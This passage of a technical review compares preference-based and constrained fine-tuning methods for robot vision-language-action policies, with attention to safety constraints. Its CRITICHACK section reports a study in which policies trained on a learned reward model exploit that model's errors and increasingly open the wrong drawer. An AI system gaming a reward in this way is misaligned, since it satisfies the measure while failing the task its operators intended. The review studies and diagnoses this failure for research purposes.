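Each figure in the first two columns averages four tasks with 128 test runs each, so a difference between two methods has a standard error of about 3 points. DPO's lead over online GRPO is suggestive at both budgets, but the world model's lead over DPO is far larger than chance would explain. Online GRPO discards its runs after each update, so a small budget allows very few updates, whereas DPO can reuse the same pairs many times. With the world model, runs are no longer scarce because the policy can train without the robot. Runs can also be repeated easily from exactly the same start, which GRPO needs and real scenes rarely allow.

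DPO did worse than the base policy in the changed scenes. Most of the loss came from a grey background, where success fell from 46.1 to 34.4 per cent, a drop of about two standard errors. Xia and colleagues' DPO baseline also got worse with a grey background in the same stacking task, although its rejected actions came from added noise rather than failed runs. Because similar drops occurred with two different kinds of preference pairs, they are less likely to be due to chance. Zhu and colleagues suspect that DPO teaches the policy to rely on irrelevant visual cues.

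They also repeated the procedure, collecting 128 new runs each time. Training in the world model kept improving the policy, but DPO became unstable, a worse result than GRAPE's, where later rounds at least did no harm. The loss Zhu and colleagues used in the world model has no reference policy or KL penalty. One possible reason it stays stable is that a policy that drifts into bad behaviour soon produces failed runs, which the next update can correct for, while a fixed set of pairs provides no such correction.

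In 30 trials each on a real arm, the base policy succeeded 53 per cent of the time, DPO 60 per cent and the world-model method 70 per cent. The order matches the simulation results, but even the largest gap is only about 1.4 standard errors.

### Giving failed actions a target

A policy can learn from a rejected action what to avoid, but not what to do instead. *RedFlow* (Yan, Li and colleagues, 2026) looks for better actions in other runs of the same policy. A vision model estimates how far the task has progressed at each moment. Each action chunk's quality score is the rise in progress around it, plus a fixed amount if the whole run succeeded or minus that amount if it failed. A clustering program then groups moments with similar progress and arm positions. If a low-scoring chunk shares a group with better ones, their weighted average becomes its corrective target.

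Training imitates every chunk to some degree, pushes the policy away from low-scoring chunks, and pulls it towards the targets where they exist. For a predicted chunk $h$, a failed chunk $a^-$ and a target $b$, the last two parts are proportional to

$$\lambda_{\text{cor}}\lVert h-b\rVert^2+\lambda_{\text{sup}}\max\big(0,\;m-\lVert h-a^-\rVert^2\big).$$

The push stops once the squared distance from the failed chunk reaches $m$, so the error on rejected actions cannot grow without limit as it did in FlowPRO's test of plain DPO. In the earlier one-coordinate example, with the rejected action at 0 and the better one at 1, the preference loss kept falling as the prediction moved past 1. Here the prediction settles at 1 if $m$ is at most 1. With a larger $m$ it settles at $\sqrt m$, which overshoots the target by a limited amount. (This holds when $\lambda_{\text{sup}}$ is at least as large as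 $\lambda_{\text{cor}}$, and Yan and colleagues set them equal.)

The comparison covers RedFlow and four other offline methods, all starting from the same π0 policy and using the same 1,536 recorded runs per LIBERO suite. Advantage-weighted regression (AWR) imitates the recorded chunks, giving more weight to those with higher quality scores. Conservative Q-learning (CQL) and implicit Q-learning (IQL) train a critic on the recorded runs. The brackets give 95 per cent confidence intervals from 500 test runs.

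| Success rate, per cent | Goal | Object | Spatial | Long tasks | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base policy | 48.6 (44.2–53.0) | 61.6 (57.3–65.8) | 63.6 (59.3–67.7) | 50.8 (46.4–55.2) | 56.2 |
| DPO | 51.8 (47.4–56.1) | 64.8 (60.5–68.9) | 66.8 (62.6–70.8) | 51.2 (46.8–55.6) | 58.7 |
| CQL | 52.6 (48.2–56.9) | 63.0 (58.7–67.1) | 70.4 (66.3–74.2) | 52.0 (47.6–56.3) | 59.5 |
| IQL | 55.4 (51.0–59.7) | 63.4 (59.1–67.5) | 71.6 (67.5–75.4) | 52.8 (48.4–57.1) | 60.8 |
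| AWR | 57.8 (53.4–62.1) | 66.8 (62.6–70.8) | 71.2 (67.1–75.0) | 53.4 (49.0–57.7) | 62.3 |
| RedFlow | 71.2 (67.1–75.0) | 70.4 (66.3–74.2) | 75.8 (71.9–79.3) | 55.2 (50.8–59.5) | 68.2 |

RedFlow's average lead over AWR is nearly four standard errors, but more than half of that lead comes from the goal suite. On the long tasks, RedFlow's interval overlaps the base policy's. The intervals don't include variation between training runs, because Yan and colleagues trained each method only once per suite.

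DPO gained only 2.5 points over the base policy, about 1.6 standard errors, even with an SFT term and a KL penalty. However, Yan and colleagues matched each bad chunk with the nearest good one in the same group, and each kept its own camera image, so the two chunks came from different states. DPO's derivation requires them to come from the same state. DPO might do better with pairs like FlowPRO's.

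AWR gained 6 points even though, at the published setting, it was close to plain imitation of the policy's own runs, failures included. It gave a chunk with a quality score of 0.24, the average for the chunks behind the corrective targets, only about 17 per cent more weight than one with a score of −0.24. The source of AWR's gain is unexplained, and it may also account for some of RedFlow's 12-point gain. The labels still matter to RedFlow, whose average fell to 38.2 per cent, well below the base policy, when Yan and colleagues shuffled which runs counted as successes.

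The ablation, which leaves out the long tasks, also tests pushing the policy away from failures separately from pulling it towards corrections. Average success was 72.5 per cent with the full method, 65.7 per cent with neither push nor pull, and 63.5 per cent with the push alone, so training the policy only on what to avoid did not help. However, only 11.6 per cent of low-scoring chunks had a target to pull towards.

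In 300 trials per method on a two-armed robot, RedFlow succeeded 224 times, AWR 192, DPO 186 and the base policy 170. RedFlow's lead over DPO is more than three standard errors, and over two thirds of it comes from folding clothes.

Yan and colleagues also measured how many new runs online methods needed to reach RedFlow's 75.8 per cent success rate on the spatial suite. PPO took 13,312 runs and GRPO 16,384, roughly nine and eleven times RedFlow's 1,536. The comparison stops at that success rate, so it does not show how much higher the online methods could go.

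### Steering a frozen policy

The guidance that *PreferenceFlow* adds to a frozen policy comes from a small network, which learns a score $F(s,a)$ for an action chunk $a$ in state $s$. It learns from human takeovers, with the person's chunk as the preferred one and a chunk that the frozen π0.5 generates from the same state as the rejected one. During each denoising step, the robot's software estimates the finished chunk $\hat a$ and adds the direction in which its score rises to the policy's velocity:

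$$v_{\text{guided}}=v+\lambda\,\nabla_{\hat a}F(s,\hat a).$$

The ideal result has the same form as DPO's optimum, with the frozen policy as the reference, but the guided steps only approximate it.

Even with frozen weights, the behaviour can move away from the demonstrations, because the gradient can be very large for actions unlike any in the training pairs. The training objective therefore includes one regulariser that penalises gradients above a set size and another that pushes the gradient towards zero near demonstrated actions, much as an SFT term protects good behaviour in a tuned policy.

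| Success rate, per cent | Full guidance weight | Reduced weight |
|---|---|---|
| Frozen policy, no guidance | 69.0 | 69.0 |
| Both regularisers | 90.5 | 90.5 |
| No limit on gradient size | 15.0 | 81.0 |
| No zero-gradient term | 5.0 | 74.5 |
| Preference loss only | Unstable | 69.0 |

These rates come from 200 trials on four precise insertion tasks. With the preference loss alone, the robot could not run stably at the weight that worked for the full version (second column). Bad guidance can do as much damage as bad training while it is switched on. When the weight was reduced enough for the robot to run stably, the guidance brought no gain.

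Ordinary imitation of the same human corrections reached 84.5 per cent success, 6 points below the preference method, a gap of about 1.8 standard errors. Randomly reversing the labels lowered success to 63.5 per cent. A simpler method, in which the frozen policy proposed five chunks and the robot executed the highest-scoring one, did at least as well as using the score's gradient, with 92 per cent success. It can only choose among movements the frozen policy already makes, so it avoids the problem of actions outside that policy's range, but it needs five full samples per decision.

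### Over-optimising a learned reward

Supporters of DPO often present the lack of a reward model as a safety advantage, since the policy has no reward model errors to exploit. *CRITICHACK* (Luo, Xu and colleagues, 2026) shows that robot policies can exploit such errors. The study used PPO to train single-task diffusion policies, rather than VLAs, to open the middle drawer of a cabinet. The reward model was Robometer, which watches a run on camera and estimates the probability that the robot did what the instruction asked.

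| Change after training, percentage points | Success | Wrong drawer opened |
|---|---|---|
| Robometer | +10.2 | +10.9 |
| RoboReward-8B, another learned reward | +5.9 | +11.6 |
| The simulator's own measure of completion | +13.9 | +1.6 |

The second column counts only runs that failed the requested task. These failures increased while the success rate rose steadily, so tracking success alone would have missed them. The learned reward caused the increase, not online training, because the same algorithm with the simulator's measure raised success and left these failures almost unchanged. A real arm opened the wrong drawer in 24.2 per cent of 120 trials after Robometer training, and in 10.0 per cent of 120 trials after training on the simulator's measure.

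Robometer had looked accurate beforehand. Given a random success and a random failure, it scored the success higher 85 per cent of the time. But in most of those failures, the robot achieved almost nothing. When the failure was a wrong-drawer run, Robometer scored the success higher only 54 per cent of the time. Zhu and colleagues take their success classifier's high overall accuracy as protection against this kind of exploitation, but an overall figure can hide the same weakness.

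Luo and colleagues explain the effect with the optimum from DPO's own derivation. For a large $\beta$, the share $p(c)$ of runs with outcome $c$ changes from its starting value $p_0(c)$ by roughly

$$\log\frac{p(c)}{p_0(c)}\approx\frac{1}{\beta}\Big(\mathbb E[r\mid c]-\mathbb E[r]\Big).$$

An outcome becomes more common if its average reward is above the average for all runs. Before training, the average reward was 0.64 for successes, 0.61 for wrong-drawer runs and 0.32 for all runs, so both outcomes should grow at similar rates. Successes grew by a factor of about 1.6 and wrong-drawer runs by about 1.8.

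Preference pairs labelled by such a model would have the same problem. This is inferred from the published scores, since Luo and colleagues did not train with DPO. If runs are paired at random, about seven in ten wrong-drawer runs would be paired with other kinds of failure, which score only about 0.18 on average. The wrong-drawer run would usually be the chosen run, and DPO would make it more likely. Methods that rank runs partly with visual models, such as GRAPE and NORA-1.5, are therefore still exposed to reward errors, even though the loss contains no reward.

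Human labels remove this particular risk, but not over-optimisation in general. FlowPRO's pairs came from an operator, and plain DPO still collapsed.

Luo and colleagues also offer a test to run before training, which takes 120 to 512 runs of the starting policy, compared with 5,040 for one training run. A person or a simulator marks the wrong-object failures, and the reward is suspect if it scores these failures above the runs they could replace. The test predicted the outcome in all nine of their studies, seven of them before training. In simulation, they could also repair the reward by returning every object the instruction did not name to its starting place, re-rendering the final images and scoring those. Training on the repaired reward raised success by 14.1 points and wrong-drawer failures by only 1.9.

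### Robot time, simulation and labour

The table leaves out the demonstrations for SFT, which every method needs.

| Method | Real runs for tuning | Simulation or extra models | Human work |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRAPE | 5 per task | Vision models for scoring | Resetting scenes |
| FlowPRO | 100 pairs for packing | None | Triggering rollbacks, resetting scenes, steering |
| PPO on OpenVLA | None | About 1.5 million steps | Building the simulation and reward |
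| GRPO in a world model | 128 for one task | Video model and success classifier | Resetting scenes |
| RedFlow | 100 to 200 per task | Progress model | Resetting scenes |
| *PreferenceFlow* | 50 per task | Preference model | Watching runs and steering |

The figure for PPO comes from gen-robot's *VLA-RL-Study*, the public release of Liu and colleagues' trained model. At OpenVLA's speed of about six actions a second, 1.5 million steps would take one real arm about 69 hours, not counting the time to reset scenes. In simulation, many copies of the robot run at once, so most of the work is building scenes that resemble the real ones closely enough.

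The offline methods avoid that burden but need people beside the robot. In the PreferenceFlow experiments, an operator steered for two to five seconds per run, or about two to four minutes for each task. The total labour was greater, because the operator also had to watch all 50 runs to know when to step in.

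## Putting safety into the ranking of trajectories

The simplest way to add safety to preference training is to keep the same loss and change how trajectories are ranked. If a fast run that clips a bottle ranks above a slower run that goes around it, TPO makes clipping the bottle more likely. Reversing the ranking makes the same loss push every step in the opposite direction. Zhang and colleagues used this property of GRAPE to train two extra policies: GRAPE-Safety, meant to collide less, and GRAPE-Efficiency, meant to finish in fewer steps.

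### Collision and path costs

GPT-4o writes GRAPE's cost functions from a prompt with a worked example, in which a robot grasps a carrot, moves it to a plate and drops it. For each stage, the example lists path constraints, such as lining up the gripper with the carrot's centre, and collision constraints, such as approaching the carrot from above. Each function returns a number, which is zero or less when the robot has met the constraint.

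In the paper's grape task, the collision cost for grasping is 0 if the gripper is above the grape and 1 otherwise. While the robot carries the grape, each obstacle within 0.1 of the gripper (ten centimetres, if the positions are in metres) adds a cost of 0.1 minus its distance from the gripper. The path cost is the straight-line distance from the gripper to its target, counted in steps of 0.01.

These functions track only the gripper, so an elbow that sweeps a bottle off the table adds no penalty. They don't include speed or force, so a light touch gets the same penalty as a hard blow. Their scales also don't match. Driving the gripper straight into an obstacle adds at most 0.1, a tenth of the penalty for approaching the grape from the side, whereas being 30 centimetres from the target adds 30. Suitable weights could correct this, but someone would have to check the scales for every new set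 of functions. Zhang and colleagues also acknowledge that setting the tolerances by hand takes expertise and can introduce subjective bias.

### How a lower tolerance reorders two runs

GRAPE counts a cost only where it exceeds a tolerance, so Zhang and colleagues trained GRAPE-Safety with a lower tolerance for collision costs and GRAPE-Efficiency with a lower one for path costs.

Suppose two runs put the grape in the bowl. The fast run takes the direct route and knocks a salt shaker, while the slow run goes around the shaker. The costs below are invented, all weights are 1, and the path tolerance stays at 0.5.

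| | Collision cost | Path cost | Total above tolerance, collision tolerance 0.5 | Total above tolerance, collision tolerance 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fast run with a collision | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.1 | 0.6 |
| Slow clean run | 0 | 0.9 | 0.4 | 0.4 |

With a collision tolerance of 0.5, the external reward is $e^{-0.1}\approx0.90$ for the fast run and $e^{-0.4}\approx0.67$ for the slow one, so the fast run ranks higher. Lowering the tolerance to 0 reduces the fast run's reward to $e^{-0.6}\approx0.55$, and the slow run then ranks higher.

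With the weights printed in the paper, however, this swap would almost never affect training. The clean run's new lead adds only about 0.001 to its full score, while the self-reward favours short runs and would subtract about 0.36 for ten extra steps at a token probability of 0.6, so the fast run would still be chosen. Since safety tuning did reduce collisions, the code probably gives the costs more weight than the formula does.

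### What the tuning changed

On the real arm, the two objectives moved the policy in opposite directions.

| Real arm | Collision rate, per cent | Average steps |
|---|---|---|
| SFT | 53.33 | 142.3 |
| GRAPE-Safety | 29.84 | 146.1 |
| GRAPE-Efficiency | 58.45 | 125.8 |

In simulation, safety tuning lowered the collision rate from 66.5 to 46.0 per cent, a drop of 20.5 percentage points and a relative reduction of 30.83 per cent. On the real arm, the rate fell by 23.5 points, a relative reduction of 44.05 per cent. One version of the abstract reports a reduction of 37.44 per cent, which is the mean of these two relative reductions. Another version gives 44.31 per cent, close to the figure for the real arm alone. After safety tuning, the robot still collided in about three of every ten real runs and nearly half of the simulated ones.

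The drop in simulation is about four standard errors if each rate comes from 200 runs, which is consistent with the figures. The real-arm sample size is harder to work out because neither 29.84 nor 58.45 per cent corresponds to a whole number of collisions out of 280 or 300 trials, the two totals in the paper. The rates may therefore be averages over task categories. With about 300 trials per policy, the safety gain would be much larger than chance would explain, but the 5-point rise in the collision rate under efficiency tuning would be only 1.3 standard errors. The rise is still plausible because the shortest route often passes close to obstacles.

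GRAPE-Safety completed 37 per cent of its simulated runs. If these were the in-domain tasks, that is higher than SFT's 28 per cent but lower than ordinary GRAPE's 43 per cent, so avoiding collisions may have lowered the success rate.

Zhang and colleagues also placed an obstacle between a white box and the black pot it had to go into. The SFT policy failed. The policy tuned for task completion put the box in the pot but hit the obstacle on the way. GRAPE-Safety completed the task without touching the obstacle. This is a single illustrated case.

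### Pairing safe successes with unsafe ones

GRAPE adds safety and success into one score, so a run that completes the task but crashes can rank above one that fails without a safety violation. *SafeVLA-Bench* (Fan, Xu and colleagues, 2026) avoids this by pairing only runs that completed the task. The benchmark checks recorded runs against up to eight kinds of limit, depending on the task. For example, contact forces must stay below 200 newtons, and no object other than the target may move more than 5 millimetres. The limits come from safety standards, hardware data and similar references, not from a language model.

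Fan and colleagues ran π0.5 eight times from each of 200 starting states on LIBERO's spatial suite. Of the 1,577 successful runs, 202 broke a safety limit, nearly always by pushing another object. They paired these with safe successes from the same starting state to get 607 preference pairs, then trained adapters with the flow-matching version of DPO plus an SFT term on the safe run. They chose $\beta=200$ because 500 and 1,000 raised the prediction error on both safe and unsafe runs, much as in likelihood displacement.

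| 200 test runs per trained policy | Success, per cent | Runs within all limits, per cent | Severity index |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting policy | 99.5 | 85.0 | 0.107 |
| SFT on random safe successes | 99.0 | 86.0 | 0.113 |
| SFT focused on the two worst tasks | 99.5 | 88.0 | 0.091 |
| DPO, mean of three training seeds | 98.7 | 90.8 | 0.060 |

The gain of 5.8 points over the starting policy is about two standard errors, and all three seeds improved. DPO's lead over the focused SFT is only about one standard error. Results ranged from 88.5 to 94.5 per cent across seeds.

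Most of the improvement came from one task, in which the robot lifts a bowl off a ramekin. The starting policy completed this task unsafely in 15 of 20 runs, compared with 5, 6 and 8 for the tuned policies. After a shorter training run that sampled the pairs uniformly, unsafe successes rose from 1 to 5 on a second task and from 9 to 11 on a third, although changes this small could be due to chance.

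The severity index measures how far a run exceeds the limit it breaks most severely. It is 0 for a safe run and reaches 1 at a fixed severe level, such as displacing an object by 10 millimetres. Dividing the average index by the share of unsafe runs gives the average severity of a violation. DPO reduced the share of unsafe runs by almost two fifths, but lowered the average severity of a violation only from about 0.71 to 0.65.

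### Ranking several levels of risk

A preference pair labels one action as better but does not capture degrees of danger. A car that slows down at a red light without stopping breaks the law but is less dangerous than one that drives through at full speed. Li, Thompson and colleagues (2026), in *Safety-Aligned Vision-Language-Action Models via Plackett-Luce Preference Learning with NLL Regularization*, trained a driving VLA on rankings of three or four actions instead of pairs.

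The Plackett–Luce model treats a ranking as a series of choices. A judge picks the best action, removes it, picks the best of the rest, and so on. For actions ranked from $y^{(1)}$ (best) to $y^{(M)}$ (worst), the probability of the ranking is

$$P\big(y^{(1)}\succ\dots\succ y^{(M)}\mid x\big)=\prod_{i=1}^{M}\frac{e^{r(x,y^{(i)})}}{\sum_{j=i}^{M}e^{r(x,y^{(j)})}}.$$

With two actions, this is the Bradley–Terry model, as *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF* (2024) notes. Li, Thompson and colleagues replace each reward with DPO's implicit reward and minimise the negative logarithm. They add an SFT term on the expert's action, weighted at 0.1, to prevent likelihood displacement, which they call probability collapse.

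If the implicit rewards can change independently, the ranking loss at first makes a dangerous action more probable. At the start of training, when every implicit reward is zero, the loss for three actions raises the reward of stopping with a strength of 2/3 and lowers that of driving through with a strength of 5/6. It also raises the reward of slowing without stopping, with a strength of 1/6, because that action ranks above driving through. This upward push reverses once the reward of driving through has fallen far enough behind. Two separate DPO pairs, each comparing stopping with one of the other actions, would lower the rewards of both dangerous actions from the start.

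Li, Thompson and colleagues also vary $\beta$ with the scene, from 0.12 in normal driving to 0.35 at red lights, near pedestrians and in turns. They expect the larger value to strengthen learning where mistakes are most dangerous. It makes the first gradients 2.9 times as large, but the loss also levels off sooner. To reach a margin of 2, the log-ratios of two actions must differ by 16.7 with the smaller $\beta$ and by 5.7 with the larger one, so the policy may change least in the most dangerous scenes.

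The data came from one town in CARLA, a driving simulator. Simple rules produced the rejected actions by altering the expert's, for example so that the car steered the wrong way in a turn or ignored a pedestrian. Each rejected action was assigned one of four risk levels. The test used 12 routes, each driven five times. The driving score combines the share of the route completed with a penalty for infractions, called the infraction factor, which is 1 when there are none.

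| Training | Driving score | Route completed, per cent | Infraction factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | 53.74 | 63.0 | 0.869 |
| DPO | 55.63 | 63.5 | 0.880 |
| Plackett–Luce | 55.87 | 64.0 | 0.880 |
| Plackett–Luce, varying $\beta$ | 56.42 | 64.3 | 0.887 |
| Plackett–Luce, varying $\beta$, SFT term | 58.26 | 65.9 | 0.891 |

Ranking several risk levels gained only 0.24 points over ordinary DPO, and the paper gives no measure of spread. The SFT term added 1.84 points, about as much as the step from SFT to DPO. A separate test of that term with $\beta$ fixed at 0.2 also scored exactly 58.26, with the same route completion. Either varying $\beta$ adds nothing once the SFT term is present, or the paper reports one run under two descriptions. A weight of 1.0 on the SFT term lowered the score to 53.79, about the level of SFT.

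*Multi-PrefDrive* (2025), an earlier paper from the same group, also used Plackett–Luce rankings and reported larger effects, including an 83.6 per cent reduction in collisions with infrastructure in another CARLA town.

A broader test found no benefit. In *Causal Scene Narration* (2026), Li, Zhang and colleagues applied the method with the SFT term to a driving model called LMDrive and tested it on 16 routes in eight towns. The driving score was 32.49 with preference training and 32.54 without, each with a 95 per cent interval of about ±3 points. They suggest that the policy had adapted to the one town in its training data, and that losses elsewhere offset any gains there. With intervals this wide, the small differences in the earlier table also look like noise.

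### No limit on how often or how badly

With ranking, a developer can change the trade-off between safety and other goals without collecting more data, by re-scoring recorded runs under new tolerances and training again. But the developer can set only tolerances and weights, and can't specify a collision rate. To get below one collision in 20 runs, for example, they would have to guess the settings, train, test and adjust, and the rate could still rise in a new scene. Training with explicit cost limits addresses this problem directly.

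GRAPE's score also limits the penalty for harm. The external reward lies between 0 and 1, so even the worst collision can lower a run's score by no more than the weight on that reward. If success has a larger weight than the external reward, a successful run beats a failed one of similar likelihood, regardless of the damage it causes. Raising the weight on the external reward to 5, against 2 for success, would let a failed run that causes no harm (5.0) narrowly beat the fast run from the earlier example (about 4.7).

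The exponential also flattens differences in severity. Costs of 5 and 10 give external rewards of 0.007 and 0.00005, which are almost indistinguishable in the full score. The loss then uses only the order of the two runs, so a rejected run that scraped a cup gives the same training signal as one that smashed it if the policy's log-ratios are the same.

Ranking also requires the policy to produce at least one safe run. At the SFT policy's simulated collision rate, five independent runs would all include a collision about 13 per cent of the time, and GRAPE would then make one of them more likely. Fan and colleagues excluded unsafe successes that had no safe counterpart, so 32 of their 202 were not used to train the policy. On one kitchen task, moving an object from a drawer to a counter, all nine policies they tested broke a limit in every successful run. Developers would need a safe demonstration,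 a different limit or a different task before they could build any pairs.

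## Safety as an explicit constraint on training or execution

GRAPE's safety tuning reduced collisions, but a developer could not specify how many collisions were acceptable. A constrained Markov decision process (CMDP) makes this possible. A Markov decision process describes a task as a series of states, actions and rewards, and the constrained version adds costs, such as 1 for each collision. The aim is to find the policy with the highest average reward among those that keep every average cost within its limit:

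$$\max_{\pi}\;J_r(\pi)\quad\text{subject to}\quad J_{c_i}(\pi)\le b_i\ \text{ for every cost } i.$$

Here $J_r$ is the average total reward of a run, $J_{c_i}$ is the average total of the $i$-th cost, and $b_i$ is the limit on that cost. (Most papers give slightly less weight to later steps when they add up these totals.)

### How the multiplier works

Standard training methods maximise a single number, so Lagrangian training converts the limit into a penalty with an adjustable weight $\lambda$, called the Lagrange multiplier. With one cost, the problem becomes

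$$\max_{\pi}\,\min_{\lambda\ge 0}\;J_r(\pi)-\lambda\big(J_c(\pi)-b\big).$$

Training alternates between improving the policy under the current $\lambda$ and updating $\lambda$ with step size $\alpha$:

$$\lambda\leftarrow\max\big(0,\;\lambda+\alpha\,(J_c(\pi)-b)\big).$$

The multiplier rises while the policy exceeds the limit and falls while the policy stays below it.

Suppose a robot can carry a cup along a fast route, carry it along a careful one, or stand still. The table uses invented numbers, and its last four columns give the reward minus $\lambda$ times the collisions.

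| | Reward | Collisions per run | $\lambda=0$ | $\lambda=0.5$ | $\lambda=1$ | $\lambda=3$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fast route | 1.0 | 0.5 | 1.00 | 0.75 | 0.50 | −0.50 |
| Careful route | 0.8 | 0.1 | 0.80 | 0.75 | 0.70 | 0.50 |
| Standing still | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

With a limit of 0.2 collisions per run and a step size of $\alpha=0.1$, the penalty weight $\lambda$ starts at zero and the fast route is best. That route exceeds the limit by 0.3, so $\lambda$ grows by 0.03 per update and passes 0.5 after 17 updates, when the careful route becomes best. The careful route is 0.1 below the limit, so $\lambda$ then falls by 0.01 per update until the fast route is best again. In the long run, the policy takes the fast route about a quarter of the time and averages 0.2 collisions per run, which meets the limit. With a fixed penalty, the developer would have to find the right weight by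 trial and error.

If the policy has not yet found the careful route, standing still becomes its best option once $\lambda$ passes 2, after 67 updates, and the robot stops attempting the task.

### SafeVLA

In *SafeVLA*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) used this method to train a VLA for a wheeled robot with one arm. They started from SPOC, an imitation-trained policy that takes two camera images and an instruction and picks one of 20 discrete actions. They then tuned it with PPO, adding a multiplier on the safety cost. This is constrained reinforcement learning, without preference pairs or a direct preference loss.

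A policy can learn to avoid only the dangers it encounters, so the training scenes were built to provoke unsafe behaviour. The scenes drew on 150,000 computer-generated homes and a library of 800,000 objects, and five kinds of violation were defined.

| Cost | What counts as a violation |
|---|---|
| Corner | Colliding in a confined space |
| Blind spot | Hitting an object that the robot saw earlier but no longer sees |
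| Fragile collection | Disturbing other objects in a cluster while handling one of them |
| Critical point | Making a precariously placed object fall, even indirectly |
| Dangerous equipment | Touching a hazardous object, such as a lit stove |

The simulator finds precariously placed objects by giving every object a tiny push and recording which ones move. Each violation has a cost of 1. The CMDP formula allows a separate limit for each cost, but the training procedure adds the five costs together and uses one multiplier for the total. Touching a lit stove therefore counts the same as bumping into a wall in a corner.

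The accompanying benchmark, Safety-CHORES, has three tasks: finding an object, picking one up, and fetching one, which combines the first two. The main baseline is FLaRe, which tunes the same SPOC policy with reinforcement learning for task success alone. A second version of FLaRe subtracts a fixed safety penalty from the reward. For each task, Zhang and colleagues set SafeVLA's cost limit at 20 per cent of FLaRe's cost at the end of training.

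| Success in per cent / average cost per run | Finding | Picking up | Fetching |
|---|---|---|---|
| SPOC, imitation only | 43.0 / 13.5 | 86.0 / 10.3 | 14.0 / 14.0 |
| FLaRe | 82.2 / 12.4 | 91.2 / 7.1 | 60.5 / 43.4 |
| FLaRe, fixed penalty | 75.0 / 4.8 | 91.8 / 7.5 | 45.0 / 18.2 |
| SafeVLA | 86.5 / 1.9 | 92.8 / 0.4 | 63.7 / 8.1 |

The paper's main result is an 83.58 per cent reduction in safety cost compared with FLaRe, with the total over the three tasks falling from 62.8 to 10.3. The reported 3.85 per cent improvement in success is also relative. Average success rose from 78 to 81 per cent, a difference of only about 1.3 standard errors. The tuning therefore made the policy much safer without a measurable loss of success.

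Training in difficult scenes improved both safety and success. When Zhang and colleagues used the same method in simple one-room scenes without the provoked dangers, the average safety cost of finding an object was 5.0 instead of 1.9, and success fell to 64.5 per cent. Among the policies that met the cost limit, the one trained with the adjustable multiplier succeeded more often than any trained with a fixed penalty.

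SafeVLA remained fairly safe when it failed. On tasks that almost no policy could complete, its average cost was 2.2, while FLaRe's rose to 71.7. Zhang and colleagues also asked GPT-4 to suggest unsafe behaviours that their rules did not name. It suggested five, including hitting walls and getting stuck in doorways. SafeVLA's total cost on these was 0.5, compared with 11.1 for FLaRe. However, the original rules already covered at least 95 per cent of such events, so this is weak evidence that the policy can avoid new dangers.

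Nearly all of the evidence comes from simulation, where the software can detect exactly what the robot has touched. A danger that no rule describes incurs no penalty, so training does not discourage it. Zhang and colleagues also ran a tuned policy on a real two-armed robot, but they report the results only as videos.

### What an average limit permits

A limit on the average number of violations per run still allows some violations. For finding an object, SafeVLA's limit is about 2.3 violations per run. For fetching, the policy still committed about eight violations per run after tuning. An average also doesn't show how violations are spread across runs. If the limit is an average of one violation per run, a policy can meet it with 99 clean runs and one run with 100 violations.

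Zhang and colleagues also analysed how safety costs varied across runs. After SafeVLA training, no run had a cost above 10, and the highest cost was 1/35 of the highest under FLaRe. The analysis presumably leaves out fetching, since the average cost there was already 8.1. They propose that future work limit the average cost of the worst runs (conditional value at risk) instead of the average over all runs.

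Combining the costs can also hide an increase in one of them. In a breakdown by type, violations in corners fell from 7.8 per run under FLaRe to 0.5 under SafeVLA, but contact with dangerous equipment rose from 0.020 to 0.065. If each figure comes from 200 runs, contacts rose from 4 to 13, which could be chance if several happened in the same run. Still, a single limit on the total cost would not prevent one type of violation from increasing while another falls.

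The limit also holds only under training conditions. When Zhang and colleagues changed the colours, lighting or materials in the test scenes, the average cost of finding an object rose to between 2.5 and 3.2, above the limit of 2.3. These costs were still far below FLaRe's 12.4 in unchanged scenes.

### Learning which states can still be kept safe

Tayal and Nambi (2026) argue in *ShieldVLA* that Lagrangian training makes the policy too cautious even where there is no danger, because it penalises safety costs throughout a task. They propose pursuing reward wherever the robot can stay safe and focusing on recovery everywhere else.

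This requires a way to recognise danger before a collision. Let $\ell(s)$ be a safety margin, such as the distance to the nearest obstacle minus a required clearance, so that a negative value means a violation. Leaving out a discount for later steps, the value of a state is

$$V(s)=\max_{\pi}\,\min_{t\ge0}\,\ell(s_t),\qquad s_0=s.$$

$V$ is the smallest margin the robot will reach if it acts as safely as possible from now on. An arm swinging towards a glass may still be ten centimetres away but moving too fast to stop in time. Its current margin is positive, but $V$ is negative because a collision is already unavoidable. Control theorists call this analysis Hamilton–Jacobi reachability.

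A second network, the safety critic, learns to estimate this value for each observation and action. Its training uses the fact that the worst margin from now on is the smaller of the current margin and the worst margin from the next state on. When the critic's estimate is above a small threshold, the policy is trained with ordinary PPO on the task reward alone. When the estimate is below the threshold, training drops the task reward and teaches the policy to choose actions that the critic rates as safer. The multiplier remains as an adjustable weight on this recovery training, but it now applies only in states that the critic has flagged.

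For the tasks with continuous actions, the critic assumes that the robot will continue with its current policy instead of the safest possible one, so it may flag a state that a better policy could still handle.

Tayal and Nambi compared their method with SafeVLA's on five simulated tasks, with 200 test runs each. A run counts as a success only if the robot reaches its goal without any violation, so success rates are lower than in Zhang and colleagues' own tests.

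| Safe success in per cent / average cost per run | SafeVLA | ShieldVLA |
|---|---|---|
| Simple simulated car | 22 / 2.7 | 32 / 1.3 |
| TurtleBot, navigation | 34 / 14.6 | 54 / 6.9 |
| Safety-CHORES, navigation | 59 / 1.8 | 68 / 1.4 |
| Safety-CHORES, fetching | 34 / 9.0 | 49 / 5.5 |
| Franka arm, reaching | 34 / 13.4 | 45 / 3.5 |

Safe success rose by an average of 13 percentage points, or about six standard errors. The paper reports an average cost reduction of 57 per cent, but the costs in its results table give 47 per cent. The 57 per cent figure is correct only if the cost on the simulated car is zero, as stated in the text, but the table lists it as 1.3.

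An ablation on the TurtleBot, a small wheeled robot, supports the argument about excess caution. When Tayal and Nambi used the same critic as a Lagrangian penalty in every state, safe success fell from 54 to 33 per cent and the average cost rose from 6.9 to 7.8. Switching between reward and recovery therefore produced most of the gain in success on this task.

The safety labels are the least convincing part of the method. In most settings nobody can measure $\ell$ directly, so a vision-language model scores each camera frame for dangers such as a nearby obstacle or a blocked path. A simple statistical model calibrates these scores using one label per run that records whether anything unsafe happened. The scores ranked a safe and an unsafe frame correctly about 61 per cent of the time on the TurtleBot and 55 per cent on Safety-CHORES navigation, compared with 50 per cent for guessing.

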